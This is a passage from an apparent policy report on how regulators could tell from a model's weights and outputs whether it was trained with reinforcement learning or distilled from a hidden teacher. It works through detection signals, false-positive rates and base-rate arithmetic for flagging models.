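A simple cutoff could be unreliable even though these ranges don't overlap. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) traces most of the unchanged weights in reinforcement learning to rounding. In bfloat16, the possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Developers use small steps because large ones make reinforcement learning unstable, and a typical step might move a weight by 0.000003. The stored value then changes only after about 20 steps in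 the same direction. If this explanation is right, unchanged weights are mainly a sign of small steps, and supervised tuning with equally small steps could leave a similar pattern.

Step size may not fully explain why supervised tuning changes weights more than reinforcement learning does, since Yuan and colleagues measured larger changes even when both methods used the same learning rate and amount of data. But an inspector wouldn't know what settings a developer had used. This mark of reinforcement learning also fades with longer training. *Sparsity Curse* found that the share of unchanged weights gradually falls as reinforcement learning goes on, so a model trained for a long time on 300-step tasks might be harder to recognise than one with a little reinforcement learning.

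A model's outputs are another clue to how it was trained. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B with the original and found that reinforcement learning substantially changed the next-token probabilities at far fewer positions than supervised tuning did. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found differences in the internal features that each method adds to a model. Like the count of unchanged weights, both comparisons require the model from before training.

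No published study seems to have tested whether these signs survive a later round of supervised tuning, but the count of unchanged weights probably doesn't. Suppose reinforcement learning leaves 70% of B's weights unchanged and the tuning that produces D leaves 10% unchanged. If the two sets of unchanged weights are unrelated, about 7% of D's weights still match the original base, which is normal for a model that has only had supervised tuning.

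Copying B into C leaves no sign of reinforcement learning in C's weights, because they changed through supervised learning. An excellent copy might reproduce B's pattern of next-token probabilities, but an inspector would have to know B's base model to recognise it.

Even a perfect detector of reinforcement learning would not be enough to apply the example rule, because nobody has shown that a regulator can tell from these signs what the rewards depended on or how long the tasks were. The relearning-speed test can't show this either, so for now a regulator needs B's training records or information from people who worked on it.

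### How many innocent models a test would flag

Suppose that a regulator screens 100 models, of which 10 have a hidden teacher, with a test that detects 95% of such models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it flags

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 9.5 + 4.5 = 14

models, and 4.5 of the 14, or about a third, are innocent. If only one model in the 100 had a hidden teacher, about five of every six flagged models would be innocent. The test would be no worse, but there would be fewer guilty models to find.

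The results of Rawat and colleagues show how much the false-positive rate matters. This table applies their rates to the same 100 models.

| Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Guilty models flagged | Innocent models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Rawat and colleagues, familiar teacher | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Rawat and colleagues, unfamiliar teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 6.8 | 23.7 |

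With an unfamiliar teacher, more than three quarters of the flagged models would be innocent. With familiar teachers there were no false positives, but in only 19 cases, and a test with a true false-positive rate of 15% would still have about a 5% chance of that result. False positives are much rarer when testing whether one model's weights descend from another's. *Witness Overlap* reports one false link in 2,400 pairs, and at that rate a regulator comparing 90 innocent models with one suspected parent would expect about 0.04 false links.

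These error rates come mostly from models whose developers were not trying to hide anything, and deliberate concealment would probably make every test less reliable.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Running such a test, with the same 95% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate, on the 14 flagged models would leave about 9 guilty models and 0.2 innocent ones. Two tests of writing style would probably misclassify the same models, so a watermark test would be a better second check if the suspected teacher has a watermark. A single flag from a teacher-tracing test is enough reason to ask a developer for its training records, but not to ban its model.
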